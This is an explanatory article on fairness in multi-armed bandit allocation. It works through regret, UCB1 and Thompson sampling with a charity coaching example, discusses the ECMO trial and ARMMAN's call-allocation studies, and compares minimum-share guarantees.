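# Fairness in Multi-Armed Bandits and Resource Allocation: Minimum Shares, Merit and Welfare in Decisions That Learn

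## Allocation by a system that learns: the bandit model

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of a decision-maker who repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options and learns how good each one is only by trying it. Statisticians and computer scientists use it to study drug trials, advertising, pricing, the assignment of work and other settings where each decision has a result now and also yields information for the next decision. *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) traces the name to an imagined slot machine with several arms, each of which pays out at its own unknown rate. An ordinary slot machine is called a "one-armed bandit" because it has one arm and robs the player. Lai and Robbins thought medicine was a worthier setting than gambling, with several treatments of unknown effect and a long line of patients.

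The model raises a question of fairness when people depend on the choices. A system that aims for the best total result soon gives nearly everything to whichever option looks best. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Those who think it is have proposed guaranteeing a minimum share, giving shares in proportion to merit, protecting the people who come first, or keeping a balance between groups. Most of these proposals modify the same basic model.

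### Arms, rounds and regret

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the standard version of the model. The system has K options, called arms, and makes one allocation in each of T rounds by picking an arm. T is called the horizon. Each pick yields a reward between 0 and 1, and the system sees only that reward, not what the other arms would have yielded. Each arm's rewards vary at random around a fixed average, called its mean reward. An arm's gap is the difference between the best arm's mean reward and its own.

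For example, a charity might have 10,000 coaching places, which it offers one at a time to members of three groups. The reward is 1 if the person reaches the goal of the coaching, such as finding a job within six months, and 0 otherwise. The true success rates are 0.7 for the first group, 0.5 for the second and 0.4 for the third, but the charity does not know them. The groups are the arms, each place is a round, the horizon is 10,000, and the gaps of the second and third groups are 0.2 and 0.3.

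If the charity knew the rates and cared only about the total, it would give every place to the first group and expect 7,000 successes. Regret is the shortfall from that figure. Because each place that goes to a weaker group costs its gap, expected regret has a simple form:

regret = 0.2 × (expected places for the second group) + 0.3 × (expected places for the third group)

An equal three-way split would produce about 5,333 successes, for a regret of about 1,667. Regret depends only on total successes, so a charity that gives 300 places to the second group and none to the third has the same regret, 60, as one that gives 200 to the third and none to the second.

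### Why the system has to explore

The obvious rule is a greedy one: try each group, then give every place to the group with the highest success rate so far. This can go wrong as soon as the charity has coached one person from each group. The person from the first group, which is the best, fails with probability 0.3, and at least one of the other two people succeeds with probability 0.7. So in about 21 cases out of 100, the first group has a success rate of zero while another group's rate is above zero. Later failures can't bring that other rate down to zero, so the first group never gets another place.

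The two-arm version of this story is a classic in the field, and *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reports that bandits with separate, unrelated arms typically carry some chance of such a permanent mistake. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves exactly when the greedy rule succeeds. It does so, for example, with a pair of arms whose means add up to a known number, because results from one arm also give information about the other. The coaching example has no such structure. Once the charity stops coaching a group, it gets no more evidence about that group, so a mistaken low opinion can last for ever.

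The remedy is exploration, which means choosing an arm to learn about it even though another currently looks better. The crudest method is to assign a fixed fraction of places at random. If the charity draws the group at random for one place in ten, each group gets at least about 333 of every 10,000 places. But even after the charity has clearly identified the first group as the best, it keeps losing about 167 successes in every further 10,000 places because of the random draws. Regret is then linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to the horizon.

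How much exploration a system needs depends on how long it will run. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, studied greedy rules that start every arm with some imaginary successes and trials, which makes them slower to abandon an arm after a few bad results. They split regret into two parts. The first comes from trying weaker arms before dropping them, and it grows as more imaginary results are added. The second is the horizon multiplied by the chance of settling permanently on a wrong arm, and it falls exponentially as more are added. In their simulations, well-tuned rules of this type matched or beat leading bandit algorithms over fixed horizons. These rules perform well on average by accepting a small chance of permanently abandoning the best arm. That risk is tolerable for a website testing button colours, but perhaps less so when the arms are groups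 of applicants.

### UCB1, step by step

A more careful method lets the data decide how much exploration each arm still deserves. Lai and Robbins built rules of this kind from upper confidence bounds, and Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a version, UCB1, simple enough to run on a pocket calculator. For the charity it goes like this:

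1. Give one place to each group.
2. Before each further place, work out an index for every group: its success rate so far plus √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of places given out so far, n is the number that went to that group, and ln is the natural logarithm.
3. Give the place to the group with the highest index, record the result, and return to step 2.

The added term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as a group receives places and grows slowly while the group waits. A group can therefore win a place because its past results are good or because it has received few places so far.

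Suppose the charity has given 100 places to each group and the records match the true rates. The bonus is then about 0.34 for every group and the indices are 1.04, 0.84 and 0.74, so the first group gets the next place. Its bonus falls with every place it gets. If the records held steady, the first group would get about 400 places in a row, by which point its index would have fallen to 0.86 and the second group's would have risen to the same level. The second group would then get one place, after which places would go to the first group again.

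The size of the bonus comes from a standard inequality about averages, which implies that, for any given number of results, a group's true success rate exceeds its index with probability at most 1/t⁴. Auer and colleagues use this to limit how many places a weaker group can receive. The weaker group can have a higher index than the stronger one only if the stronger group's record is far below its true rate, the weaker group's record is far above its true rate, or the weaker group's bonus is more than half the gap between their true rates. The first two are so rare that they add only about four places on average, however long the horizon. The third becomes impossible once the weaker group has received 8 ln T / gap² places.

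For the charity, 8 ln 10,000 is about 73.7. Dividing by 0.2² gives 1,842 places for the second group, and dividing by 0.3² gives 819 for the third. After that, UCB1 rarely gives either group more places. Even if both groups used their full allowance, the charity would lose only about 616 of the 7,000 successes.

These figures are upper bounds from a proof, and the actual numbers are much lower. In *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, Khamaru and Zhang (2024) derived a formula for the number of rounds each arm gets when the horizon is long, for a close relative of UCB1 that uses ln T in place of ln t. In the coaching example, the formula gives about 9,534 places to the first group, 310 to the second and 156 to the third, a loss of roughly 109 successes.

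### Logarithmic regret, and what it leaves for the weaker groups

Both the ceiling and the formula grow with the logarithm of the horizon, so regret does too. Lai and Robbins had already proved that regret cannot grow more slowly than this under any rule that performs well whatever the true rates are. That condition excludes rules such as always serving the first group, which would do best here but fail badly wherever another group was best. In the long run, any rule that meets the condition must give a weaker arm at least ln T / I rounds, where I measures how easily that arm's results can be told apart from the best arm's.

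The second group's true rate might be slightly above 0.7, and its record of 0.5 might be bad luck. A rule that gave the group too few places to rule this out would do badly if it were true, and the more places the charity has to allocate, the stronger the evidence it needs to rule it out. For success-or-failure rewards, I is about 0.087 for rates of 0.5 and 0.7, and about 0.192 for 0.4 and 0.7, so the minimum is about 106 places for the second group and 48 for the third. The theorem is about very long horizons, so at 10,000 places these numbers are a guide rather than a strict limit.

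Here is the second group's position as the charity grows, with the success rates unchanged:

| Places in total | Ceiling for UCB1 (Auer and colleagues) | Estimate from the formula of Khamaru and Zhang | Long-run minimum for any good rule (Lai and Robbins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,842 (18%) | 310 (3.1%) | 106 (1.1%) |
| 100,000 | 2,303 (2.3%) | 497 (0.5%) | 132 (0.13%) |
| 1,000,000 | 2,763 (0.28%) | 656 (0.07%) | 158 (0.02%) |

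The second group's number of places keeps rising, but its share shrinks towards zero. When the charity expands from 10,000 places to 100,000, the group receives fewer than 200 of the 90,000 new places on the middle estimate, even though half its members succeed when they get coaching. Giving a fixed fraction of places to a group with a gap above zero adds a fixed amount of regret per round on average, so total regret grows linearly. A rule with logarithmic regret has to let that fraction shrink to zero, which is why a guaranteed minimum share conflicts with the standard measure of success.

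The system gives the weaker groups a few places to gain information about them, not for their benefit. It gives more to the second group than to the third because a rate of 0.5 is harder to distinguish from 0.7 than a rate of 0.4 is.

Nearly equal arms fare better until the horizon T becomes large. Khamaru and Zhang show that UCB divides rounds equally among arms whose gaps are tiny compared with √(ln T / T). For two arms, *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2021) proves that the better arm's share tends to one when the gap is large on that scale. The scale shrinks as T grows, so a difference that hardly matters in a local scheme can nearly exclude a group from a very large one. With two groups whose success rates are 0.70 and 0.69, Khamaru and Zhang's formula gives the weaker group about 42% of 10,000 places, 11% of a million and 0.3% of a hundred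 million.

### Thompson sampling

The other algorithm that recurs in this literature is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 with patients in mind. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) describes the version for outcomes that are either successes or failures. The charity counts each group's successes S and failures F. Before each place, it draws one random number per group from a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1. This distribution is flat between 0 and 1 before any results come in, then narrows around the group's success rate. The group with the highest draw gets the place, and the charity updates that group's count. A group with a poor or short record keeps some chance at every place, which matches the probability that it is the best group given the results so far. In one three-arm illustration in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*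 (2017), the arms' chances of selection are about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Regret again grows only logarithmically when the gaps are fixed, so the weaker groups' shares of places shrink toward zero here too.

### Three places for people in the model

In the coaching example the arms are groups of people who want the places. *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2020) gives similar examples, such as crowd-workers who need a supply of tasks, advertisers who compete for space on a search page, and men and women to whom a platform may or may not show an advertisement. These people are harmed when the system does not choose them, because an arm that it ignores gets nothing. The reward in the model usually belongs to somebody else, such as the platform or the charity.

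In a clinical trial, though, the arms are drugs and each round is a patient who receives one of them. Suppose the same numbers, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, are the success rates of three coaching methods, and 10,000 clients arrive one after another. UCB1 tries each method once at the start, so one of the first three clients gets the method with a 0.4 chance of success. The ten-thousandth client will very probably get the one with 0.7. Everybody receives coaching, but the early clients get the worse methods more often, and the later ones benefit from what the system learned.

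People can also be separate from the arms and the rounds, as groups or users who are all affected by every choice. Suppose the charity must pick one timetable for everybody each week, and evenings suit one group while mornings suit another. Each arm then has a separate mean reward for each group, and no arm may be best for all of them. Researchers call this a multi-agent bandit. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) applies it to taxi drivers (the agents) and pickup zones (the arms), where the same zone is worth different amounts to different drivers. Regret can't be defined until someone decides how to combine the groups' rewards, so even the goal is open to dispute. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) points out that an agent can do well on average under such a combination even if the system never selects the option that agent likes best.

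One programme can contain people in more than one of these positions. The charity's groups are arms, but each person who gets a place also occupies a round and has a 0.4 or 0.7 chance of success. Disagreements about what fairness requires are partly about which of these people to protect, and a rule that makes sense for one position can be pointless in another. Guaranteeing every arm a share is a serious proposal when the arms are three groups of applicants, but when they are drugs, which have no claim to be used, it does nothing for patients and may well harm them.

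## The case for maximising total benefit

On one view of fairness, the charity in the coaching example needs no rule beyond its original aim of helping as many people as it can, counting each of them equally. Suppose it moves 1,000 of its 10,000 places from the first group, whose success rate is 0.7, to the second, whose rate is 0.5. Those places then lead to 500 successes instead of 700. Nobody can say in advance which 200 people lose out, but each of them loses as much as someone in the second group who would have succeeded but never got a place.

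This is a utilitarian argument, which ranks policies by the sum of everyone's benefits. Its defenders regard it as a theory of fairness, since nobody's benefit counts for more than anyone else's. They can also ask what people would choose if they didn't know which group they belonged to. Suppose 10,000 people in each of the three groups want coaching. If every place goes to the first group, 7,000 of the 30,000 succeed through the programme. An equal split produces about 5,333 successes. Someone equally likely to be any of the 30,000 has a 23% chance of success under the first policy and an 18% chance under the second. An obvious objection is that real applicants do know their group, and members of the other two have no chance under the policy this reasoning supports.

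The argument also depends on measuring benefit as the difference a place makes. Suppose 60% of the first group would have found work without coaching, against 10% of the second. Coaching then adds 0.1 to a person's chances in the first group and 0.4 in the second, so maximising total benefit means giving every place to the second group. The same principle therefore favours the worst-off when help does most for them, but leaves them without help when others would gain more.

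### Thompson's patients

The principle is easiest to accept when the arms are medical treatments, because dropping a poor treatment excludes nobody. Thompson's 1933 paper considered this setting. A conventional trial gives every patient the same chance of each treatment until the end, even if one appears to be working better. With two arms of equal size, half the patients get the worse treatment, and with five, about four-fifths get something other than the best. Thompson hoped to spare many of the "individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment", a phrase that Berry (2025) quotes in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* as the ethical starting point of the field.

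A follow-up paper by Thompson (1935), *On the Theory of Apportionment*, explains the reasoning behind Thompson sampling. Let P be the probability, given the results so far, that treatment A is better than treatment B, and let f be the fraction of patients who get A. A patient wrongly gets A with probability f × (1 − P) and wrongly gets B with probability (1 − f) × P. Thompson wanted these two risks to be equal, which requires f = P. If A has an 80% chance of being better, this rule gives A to 80% of patients. Each risk is then 0.16, for a total of 0.32, compared with 0.5 under an even split. Giving A to everybody would cut the next patient's risk to 0.2, but the trial would produce no more data on B.

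Thompson tested the rule by shaking ball bearings of two colours in a cardboard box lid bent into a triangle. After each shake, the balls lined up along the long side, and he read the next assignment from their order. In two runs of 100 imaginary patients each, with failure rates of 75% and 25% for the two treatments, the worse treatment went to three patients in one run and four in the other. With failure rates of 75% and 50%, it went to 23 and 14 patients.

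Berry, a statistician who has designed trials of this kind for decades, argues that a patient inside a trial matters as much as one who falls ill after it. This conflicts with the Belmont Report, the standard American statement of research ethics, which separates research from treatment and defines the purpose of research as producing general knowledge. Berry calculates the benefit of adapting for two treatments whose success rates are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trial that ignores its own results succeeds with half its patients on average. With 100 patients, the best adaptive rule succeeds with about 65%, close to the two-thirds expected if the better treatment were known from the start.

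However, counting everybody equally doesn't always favour adaptive assignment, because future patients count too. Coronary artery disease kills about 380,000 people a year in the United States, and Berry accepts that a large conventional trial may roughly maximise total benefit in that case, since so many later patients gain from a clear answer. Tay-Sachs disease affects fewer than 50 American newborns a year. Because so few patients would be outside the trial, Berry would give a promising new therapy to every available child until the death rate showed that it was no improvement. *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* likewise gives priority to patients in the trial when they make up much of the population with the disease.

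Statisticians call the general method response-adaptive randomisation. The trial still assigns patients at random, but their chances of getting each treatment change as results come in. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, found that the method remains rare in medicine despite nearly 90 years of theory. They quote one opponent who advises anybody offered such a design to "Just Say No". Much of the suspicion of these designs goes back to a trial with twelve patients.

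### The ECMO trial

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) takes over the work of failing lungs by pumping blood out of the body, through an artificial lung and back. By the early 1980s several hospitals had used it on newborn babies who were close to death. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues at the University of Michigan wanted a randomised trial but were reluctant to withhold a possibly life-saving treatment from half the babies. In the trial reported in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (1985), they admitted only babies whose risk of death on conventional treatment they estimated at 80% or more.

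Their method, the randomised play-the-winner rule, works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. For each new baby, the statisticians draw a ball, assign its treatment and put it back. A survival on ECMO or a death on conventional treatment adds an ECMO ball, and the opposite outcomes add a conventional ball. Once they have added ten balls for one treatment, they stop randomising and give that treatment to every later baby.

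The first baby got ECMO and survived, so the urn held two ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The second baby had a one-in-three chance of conventional treatment, got it and died, which raised the odds in favour of ECMO to three to one. Every later baby got ECMO and survived, and by the tenth baby the chance of conventional treatment was one in eleven. Random assignment then ended, and two more babies got ECMO. In all, the eleven babies on ECMO lived to leave hospital, and the one on conventional treatment died. If the researchers' estimate of the risk was right, splitting the same twelve babies evenly would have led to about five deaths among the six on conventional treatment.

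The result was disputed mainly because one control baby can't show much. He was the oldest of the twelve when he was assigned his treatment and one of the two lightest, so he may have died partly because he was already so ill. The case for ECMO therefore rested on the belief that such babies nearly always died without it. Bartlett and colleagues put the probability that ECMO was better at 1.0, but only by assuming that conventional treatment had a death rate of 90%. They also counted every baby who met the entry criteria during the trial or in the months after it. All 19 who had ECMO survived, and all five who went without it died. The comparison isn't fair, because the doctors had kept two of the five out of the trial for other grave conditions.

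Later events made the results harder to interpret. Three of the eleven survivors eventually died, two from conditions they had been born with and one at 18 months, having had a brain haemorrhage while on ECMO. At least four of the children showed developmental delay or mild neurological problems, which the original illness or the treatment might have caused.

The trial's consent procedure was also disputed. The researchers assigned each baby a treatment first and asked the parents for permission only if it was ECMO. They thought distraught parents could not properly weigh the options and would feel guilty if their child died after they made the "wrong" choice. The control baby's parents therefore had no say in whether chance should decide his treatment.

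Bartlett and colleagues concluded that they should have started with two or three balls of each kind, which would probably have put more babies in the control group. According to Robertson and colleagues, the lopsided result was one reason for a second ECMO trial, this time with fixed randomisation, and the controversy kept response-adaptive designs largely out of medicine for about 20 years. *The Story of ECMO* calls the 1985 study the critical trial and says the treatment became standard practice for newborns.

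A defender of total benefit can accept most of this criticism. The total includes babies in other hospitals, whose doctors needed convincing evidence before they changed their practice. A design that spares a few babies inside the trial may do worse overall if it doesn't settle which treatment is better and a second trial has to give more babies the weaker one.

### Phone calls to mothers in India

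The arms in the ECMO trial were treatments, whereas for the Indian non-profit ARMMAN they are the women it serves. ARMMAN sends automated health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the World Bank's poverty line. Many stop listening, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can get a woman to start listening again, but the staff can call only a small fraction of the women each week.

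ARMMAN's research partners, mostly at Google and Harvard, treated this as a restless bandit, a problem in which each arm has a state that can change whether or not the system chooses it. A woman counts as engaged in a week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. She may start or stop listening with or without a call, so the system needs her chances of doing so in both cases. It then ranks the women by the Whittle index, the smallest imaginary reward for not calling a woman that would make the planner indifferent to whether she is called. The more a call would improve her future listening, the higher the index. A woman whose chance of listening again would rise from 10% to 40% with a call normally ranks above one whose chance would rise from 60% to 65%.

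Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, tried this with 23,003 women over seven weeks, dividing them at random into three groups. All three groups kept getting the automated messages. One group got no calls from ARMMAN beyond those the women requested. In another, staff made an average of 225 calls a week, taking the women in turn by order of enrolment. In the last, staff made the same number of calls to the women with the highest index.

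The outcome measure takes the net fall since the start in the number of women listening and adds it up over the weeks, so a woman who stops for five weeks counts five times. The group without calls had 1,944 of these engagement drops. The bandit's calls prevented 622 of them, and calls in order of enrolment prevented 101.

The bandit directed calls to women who had stopped listening. In the first week, all of its calls went to them, compared with 64% under turn-taking. By the seventh week, 31.2% of the disengaged women whom staff had called under the bandit were listening again, against 13.7% under turn-taking. This is good evidence for the utilitarian argument, since turn-taking, the rule that looks most even-handed, used as much staff time and achieved very little. The evidence is weaker than the totals suggest, though. At the usual 5% level, the bandit's advantage over no calls was statistically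 significant (p = 0.044), but its advantage over turn-taking was not (p = 0.098).

*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of the whole project, reports that the system went into regular use in April 2022 and has served more than 350,000 mothers. It also describes a second trial, with 9,000 women, that compared two ways of training the prediction model. A "two-stage" model learns to predict each woman's behaviour accurately, and the system then ranks the women by those predictions. A "decision-focused" model learns directly to produce rankings that lead to more listening.

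| Trial and method of choosing | Women in group | Calls a week | Engagement drops prevented | Reduction compared with no calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mate and colleagues: restless bandit | 7,668 | about 225 | 622 | 32% |
| Mate and colleagues: order of enrolment | 7,668 | about 225 | 101 | 5% |
| Verma and colleagues: decision-focused | 3,000 | 300 | 560 | 31% |
| Verma and colleagues: two-stage | 3,000 | 300 | 181 | 10% |

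The gain evidently depends a lot on the predictions. The two-stage approach did well in the first trial, but in the second it prevented only a third as many drops as the alternative.

Listening matters only if it improves health, so *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) looked for health effects among 34,453 women who registered in late 2023. The researchers used the same method to select women in each half of this group, but staff called only those selected in one half. The researchers then surveyed the selected women in both halves. In the first two of the three monthly intakes, 30.6% of the women who got calls were still taking calcium after the birth, against 24.4% of the comparison group (p = 0.041). For iron the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098). The women who got calls also scored better on a question about the baby's birth weight. However, the "correct"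 answer was a weight of 2.5 kg or more, so the score may reflect heavier babies as much as better knowledge.

The other twenty or so survey questions showed no clear difference, and neither did the third intake, whose members already listened more. The comparison may also overstate the effect of the calls, because the surveyed women in the first half had all answered the health worker's call, and people who answer such calls may already be more interested in the programme. The calls probably did some good, but their effect on health is much less certain than their effect on listening.

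### People who look unpromising early

The main objection to maximising is that it relies on estimates that can be wrong about people, who then lose the chance to correct them. The greedy rule is the extreme case, because a little early bad luck can lead it to exclude even the best group for ever.

Defenders reply that good algorithms keep exploring. UCB1's uncertainty bonus for a group grows while that group goes unchosen, and Thompson sampling never cuts a group's chance of being chosen to exactly zero. In some runs of the ball-bearing machine, Thompson deliberately gave the better treatment an unfavourable start, and he was pleased at how quickly it regained the lead.

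The reply works well over long horizons and for large groups, but it is weaker in short runs. Robertson and colleagues simulated trials with 200 patients and two treatments that succeed 25% and 35% of the time. In about 14% of these trials, Thompson sampling gave the worse treatment to at least 20 more patients than the better one. Tossing a coin for each patient did so in only about 7%. When the better treatment succeeded 45% of the time, Thompson sampling was much less likely than the coin toss to do this. With 654 patients and the original success rates, the risk was much smaller, but Thompson sampling could still get stuck on the worse treatment. On average, it came close to the highest possible number of successes, but that average includes trials in which most patients got the worse treatment.

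The reply also depends on the system exploring, and some systems that allocate help to people do not explore. In the first ARMMAN trial, Mate and colleagues sorted women into 40 clusters using data on 4,238 earlier participants. For each cluster, they calculated one index for engaged women and one for disengaged women, and they looked up these 80 values every week. A woman's cluster depended on details she gave at registration, such as age, education and income. If calls had seldom worked for earlier women like her, her own response to a call could not change the system's estimate of how much calls would help her. In the first week, the bandit's calls went to women in only four clusters.

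ARMMAN's staff also set limits on the calls. In the 2025 study, each woman could get only one, partly because the organisation discouraged repeated calls to women whose listening hadn't changed. This spreads the calls across more women but rules out a second attempt with anyone. To check that their numbers still worked, women were eligible only if they had answered a message in the previous four weeks. This left 19,970 of the 34,453 who had registered. Some of the others had presumably changed numbers or lost access to a phone. These problems are common in poor households and are little guide to how much a woman would gain from the programme.

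Better exploration would help in cases like these, but only by correcting mistakes. If the charity's second group really gains less from coaching, more evidence makes the charity more confident in turning that group away. Anyone who thinks the group is still owed some of the places must argue for that on grounds other than total benefit.

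## The case for a guaranteed minimum share

People who favour a guaranteed minimum share think the charity should keep some places for the second and third groups even if coaching does more for the first. Their rule guarantees each group a minimum fraction of the places, fixed in advance, whatever its results. Researchers call this fraction a floor. With a floor of 20% for every group, the charity would give 2,000 of its 10,000 places to each of the second and third groups and the remaining 6,000 to the first. It could then expect about 6,000 successes, 1,000 fewer than if the first group got every place. Defenders of floors give several reasons for accepting such a loss.

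### Reasons for a floor

The simplest reason to guarantee a minimum share is that somebody has promised it. *Combinatorial Sleeping Bandits with Fairness Constraints* (Li, Liu and Ji, 2019) gives the example of a website that sells advertising space for a fixed fee over a set period. The advertiser has paid for a minimum number of appearances, so the site must keep showing the advert even if few people click on it. Its other examples include a wireless network in which many devices compete to send data through one access point. A connection that delivers too little data may be useless, so engineers set a minimum delivery rate for each device, which they call quality of service.

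Patil and colleagues base their case for a minimum share on equal access to opportunities. They cite a lawsuit in which the US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused Facebook of discrimination in housing advertisements. An algorithm that maximises revenue may learn that an advert earns more when men see it, and then show it mostly to men. Women miss the chance to find out about the home, although nobody meant to exclude them. Separate minimum shares for women and men would ensure that both groups saw the advert, whatever it earned from each.

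They also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would accept behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or circumstances. Rawls thought they would not gamble with their basic prospects and would look first at how the worst-off fared, though utilitarians use a similar thought experiment to defend maximising the total. If each of the charity's groups has 10,000 applicants, 20% floors give someone in the third group an 8% chance of success instead of none.

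But the same reasoning can justify a floor above 20%. If only the worst-placed group's chance of success mattered, the charity would give about 24% of places to the first group, 34% to the second and 42% to the third, so that everyone had the same 17% chance. The veil of ignorance may support some protection for the weaker groups, but it doesn't determine how large the floor should be.

Other defenders worry about how people react to neglect. Claure, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, imagine a factory robot that brings parts to two workers, one fast and one slow. If the robot nearly always serves the fast worker, the slow one may stop trusting it, and the team may stop working well together. In their experiment with a team game, weaker players trusted the system more when it guaranteed each player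 a third of the turns than when it guaranteed a quarter. Li and colleagues similarly expect crowd-workers to be more satisfied, and more willing to take part, if a platform guarantees them some of the tasks.

*Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026), a study of the ride-hailing firm Lyft, provides some evidence for this. It found that an earnings guarantee and clearer information about pay each increased drivers' engagement. However, the guarantee covered drivers' earnings, not their share of the rides.

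Trust is a weaker reason for a guaranteed minimum share than a promise or a right to equal access, because it depends on how people behave. If the slow worker can't leave, or doesn't mind waiting, trust gives the robot's owner no reason to guarantee a minimum.

### Three strengths of guarantee

A floor of 20% can mean quite different things. The weakest version concerns only the long-run average. Let N(t) be the number of places a group has received among the first t, and let r be its floor. Li and colleagues require that

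average of N(t) / t ≥ r, in the limit as t grows without end

where the average is over all the ways that chance could have gone. Because this condition is about the limit, it puts no restriction on any finite period. The table shows two ways to hand out ten places that both give the third group its 20%. A group's shortfall is the number of places it should have had by then, rounded down, minus the number it has had.

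| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunched order: group served | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Third group's shortfall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread order: group served | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Third group's shortfall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the bunched order, the third group waits while the other two take eight places. If each entry in that row stood for 1,000 places, the third group would wait while the others took 8,000, which would take more than three years at 50 places a week. The charity would still meet the long-run guarantee if it repeated this cycle for ever. Li and colleagues also found a long delay in a simulation, where an algorithm that gave high priority to reward kept one arm below its guaranteed half share for roughly the first 10,000 rounds.

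A stronger version gives each group a minimum chance at every place:

probability that the group gets place t, given everything so far ≥ r, for every t

One of the two algorithms that Claure and colleagues propose gives each group an *ex ante* guarantee, which sets a minimum chance before each draw rather than a minimum number of places. A group whose chance is 20% every time has an 11% risk of getting none of the next ten places, but it will almost certainly get between 160 and 240 of the next 1,000. Each chance must be calculated given everything that has happened so far. Otherwise, the charity could draw one group at random on the first day and give it all 10,000 places, since before that draw each group would have a one-third chance at every place.

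Patil and colleagues want a guarantee that holds at every moment and leaves nothing to luck:

⌊r × t⌋ − N(t) ≤ α, for every t

The brackets mean "rounded down", so the left-hand side is the shortfall in the table. The tolerance, α, is the largest shortfall the designer will accept. If α is 0, the rule permits the spread order but not the bunched one, and if α is 1, it permits both. The three-year wait would need a tolerance of 1,600.

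Even with a tolerance of zero, this rule doesn't guarantee regular service, because early places count as credit. If the third group gets 100 of the first 300 places while the system is exploring, the charity owes it nothing more until place 505. This may be acceptable for coaching, but it would be dangerous for patients who need regular checks. *Planning to Fairly Allocate* (2021), which covers healthcare among other uses, therefore lets a designer require at least one intervention for each person in every set interval, such as seven days. *On the Regularity and Fairness of Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit* (Wu and Li, 2025) addresses a similar problem for people watching video over a wireless network. Its algorithm counts the rounds since each user last received a reward and gives users higher priority as that count rises.

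### Choosing the fractions

Someone outside the system has to choose the floors, because the results don't determine them. A contract or a regulator may set the number, or the platform may set its own, as Lyft did with its earnings guarantee. The Lyft study suggests that such guarantees could replace legal minimum wages, but a company that chooses its own floor can also lower it.

*Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two common standards for groups. One gives every group the same probability of selection, and the other gives each group a probability proportional to its size. It also describes a rule with both a floor and an upper limit, intended to stop personalised news feeds from becoming polarised.

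Patil and colleagues require every floor to be below 1/k, where k is the number of arms. They reason that promising one arm more than an equal share would be unfair to the others. The charity has three groups, so every floor would have to be below a third. But this cap is hard to defend in general. If 60% of the applicants belong to the second group, a floor based on group size would exceed the cap. The 42% share that the third group gets when only the worst-placed are considered would also exceed it.

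Li and colleagues object that the cap covers only special cases. In one of their simulations, the system serves up to two of three arms in each round, so the arms' floors of 50%, 60% and 40% can add up to 150%. When the system can choose only one arm per round and every arm is always available, the floors can add up to at most 100%. Availability also limits each floor, so an arm that is present in 70% of rounds cannot have a floor of 80%. Li and colleagues call the set of all combinations of floors that some policy could satisfy the feasibility region.

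A designer can also guarantee results instead of rounds, as Wu and Li do. Suppose the charity promises each group an average of one success for every ten places it hands out overall. The first group needs about 14% of places to achieve this, the second 20% and the third 25%, so the group with the lowest success rate gets the largest guaranteed share. The charity could raise the promise to nearly 1.7 successes for every ten places, but no further. Floors on rounds can be checked for feasibility by adding them up, but the feasibility of floors on results depends on success rates that the charity doesn't know at the start.

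The designer also has to decide whether the floors belong to individuals or to groups. In the first ARMMAN trial, staff could make about 225 calls a week to a group of 7,668 women. An equal guarantee for each woman could have been at most one call every 34 weeks, and the trial lasted seven weeks. *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (Pokhriyal, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching floors to groups when there are too many individuals, and notes that law and ideas of social justice often concern groups. The system could then meet a group's floor by choosing the same person every time, so the paper divides each group's rounds among its members according to merit.

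### Filling a share with suitable work

A floor is cheaper if the system can choose which rounds count towards it. In a contextual bandit, the system sees some information about each round, called the context, before it chooses an arm. Chen, Modi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, define a floor v for this setting. At every round, each arm must satisfy

sum over all contexts of (how often the context occurs × the arm's chance of selection in that context) ≥ v

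An arm can get nothing in some contexts if it gets enough in others. The minimum share v is below one divided by the number of arms, so it can always be met, for example by choosing arms with equal probability in every context.

Suppose the charity serves only the first two groups, and half its places are for interview practice and half for computer training. The first group's success rates are 0.8 for interviews and 0.6 for computing, while the second group's are 0.45 and 0.55. If the charity reserves a random 20% of all places for the second group, it has 400 fewer successes per 10,000 places than if it gave every place to the first group. If it instead gives the second group 40% of the computing places and no interview places, the group still gets 20% of all places, but the loss falls to 100. If the second group had a higher success rate than the first in computing, the floor would not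 reduce total successes until it exceeded 50%.

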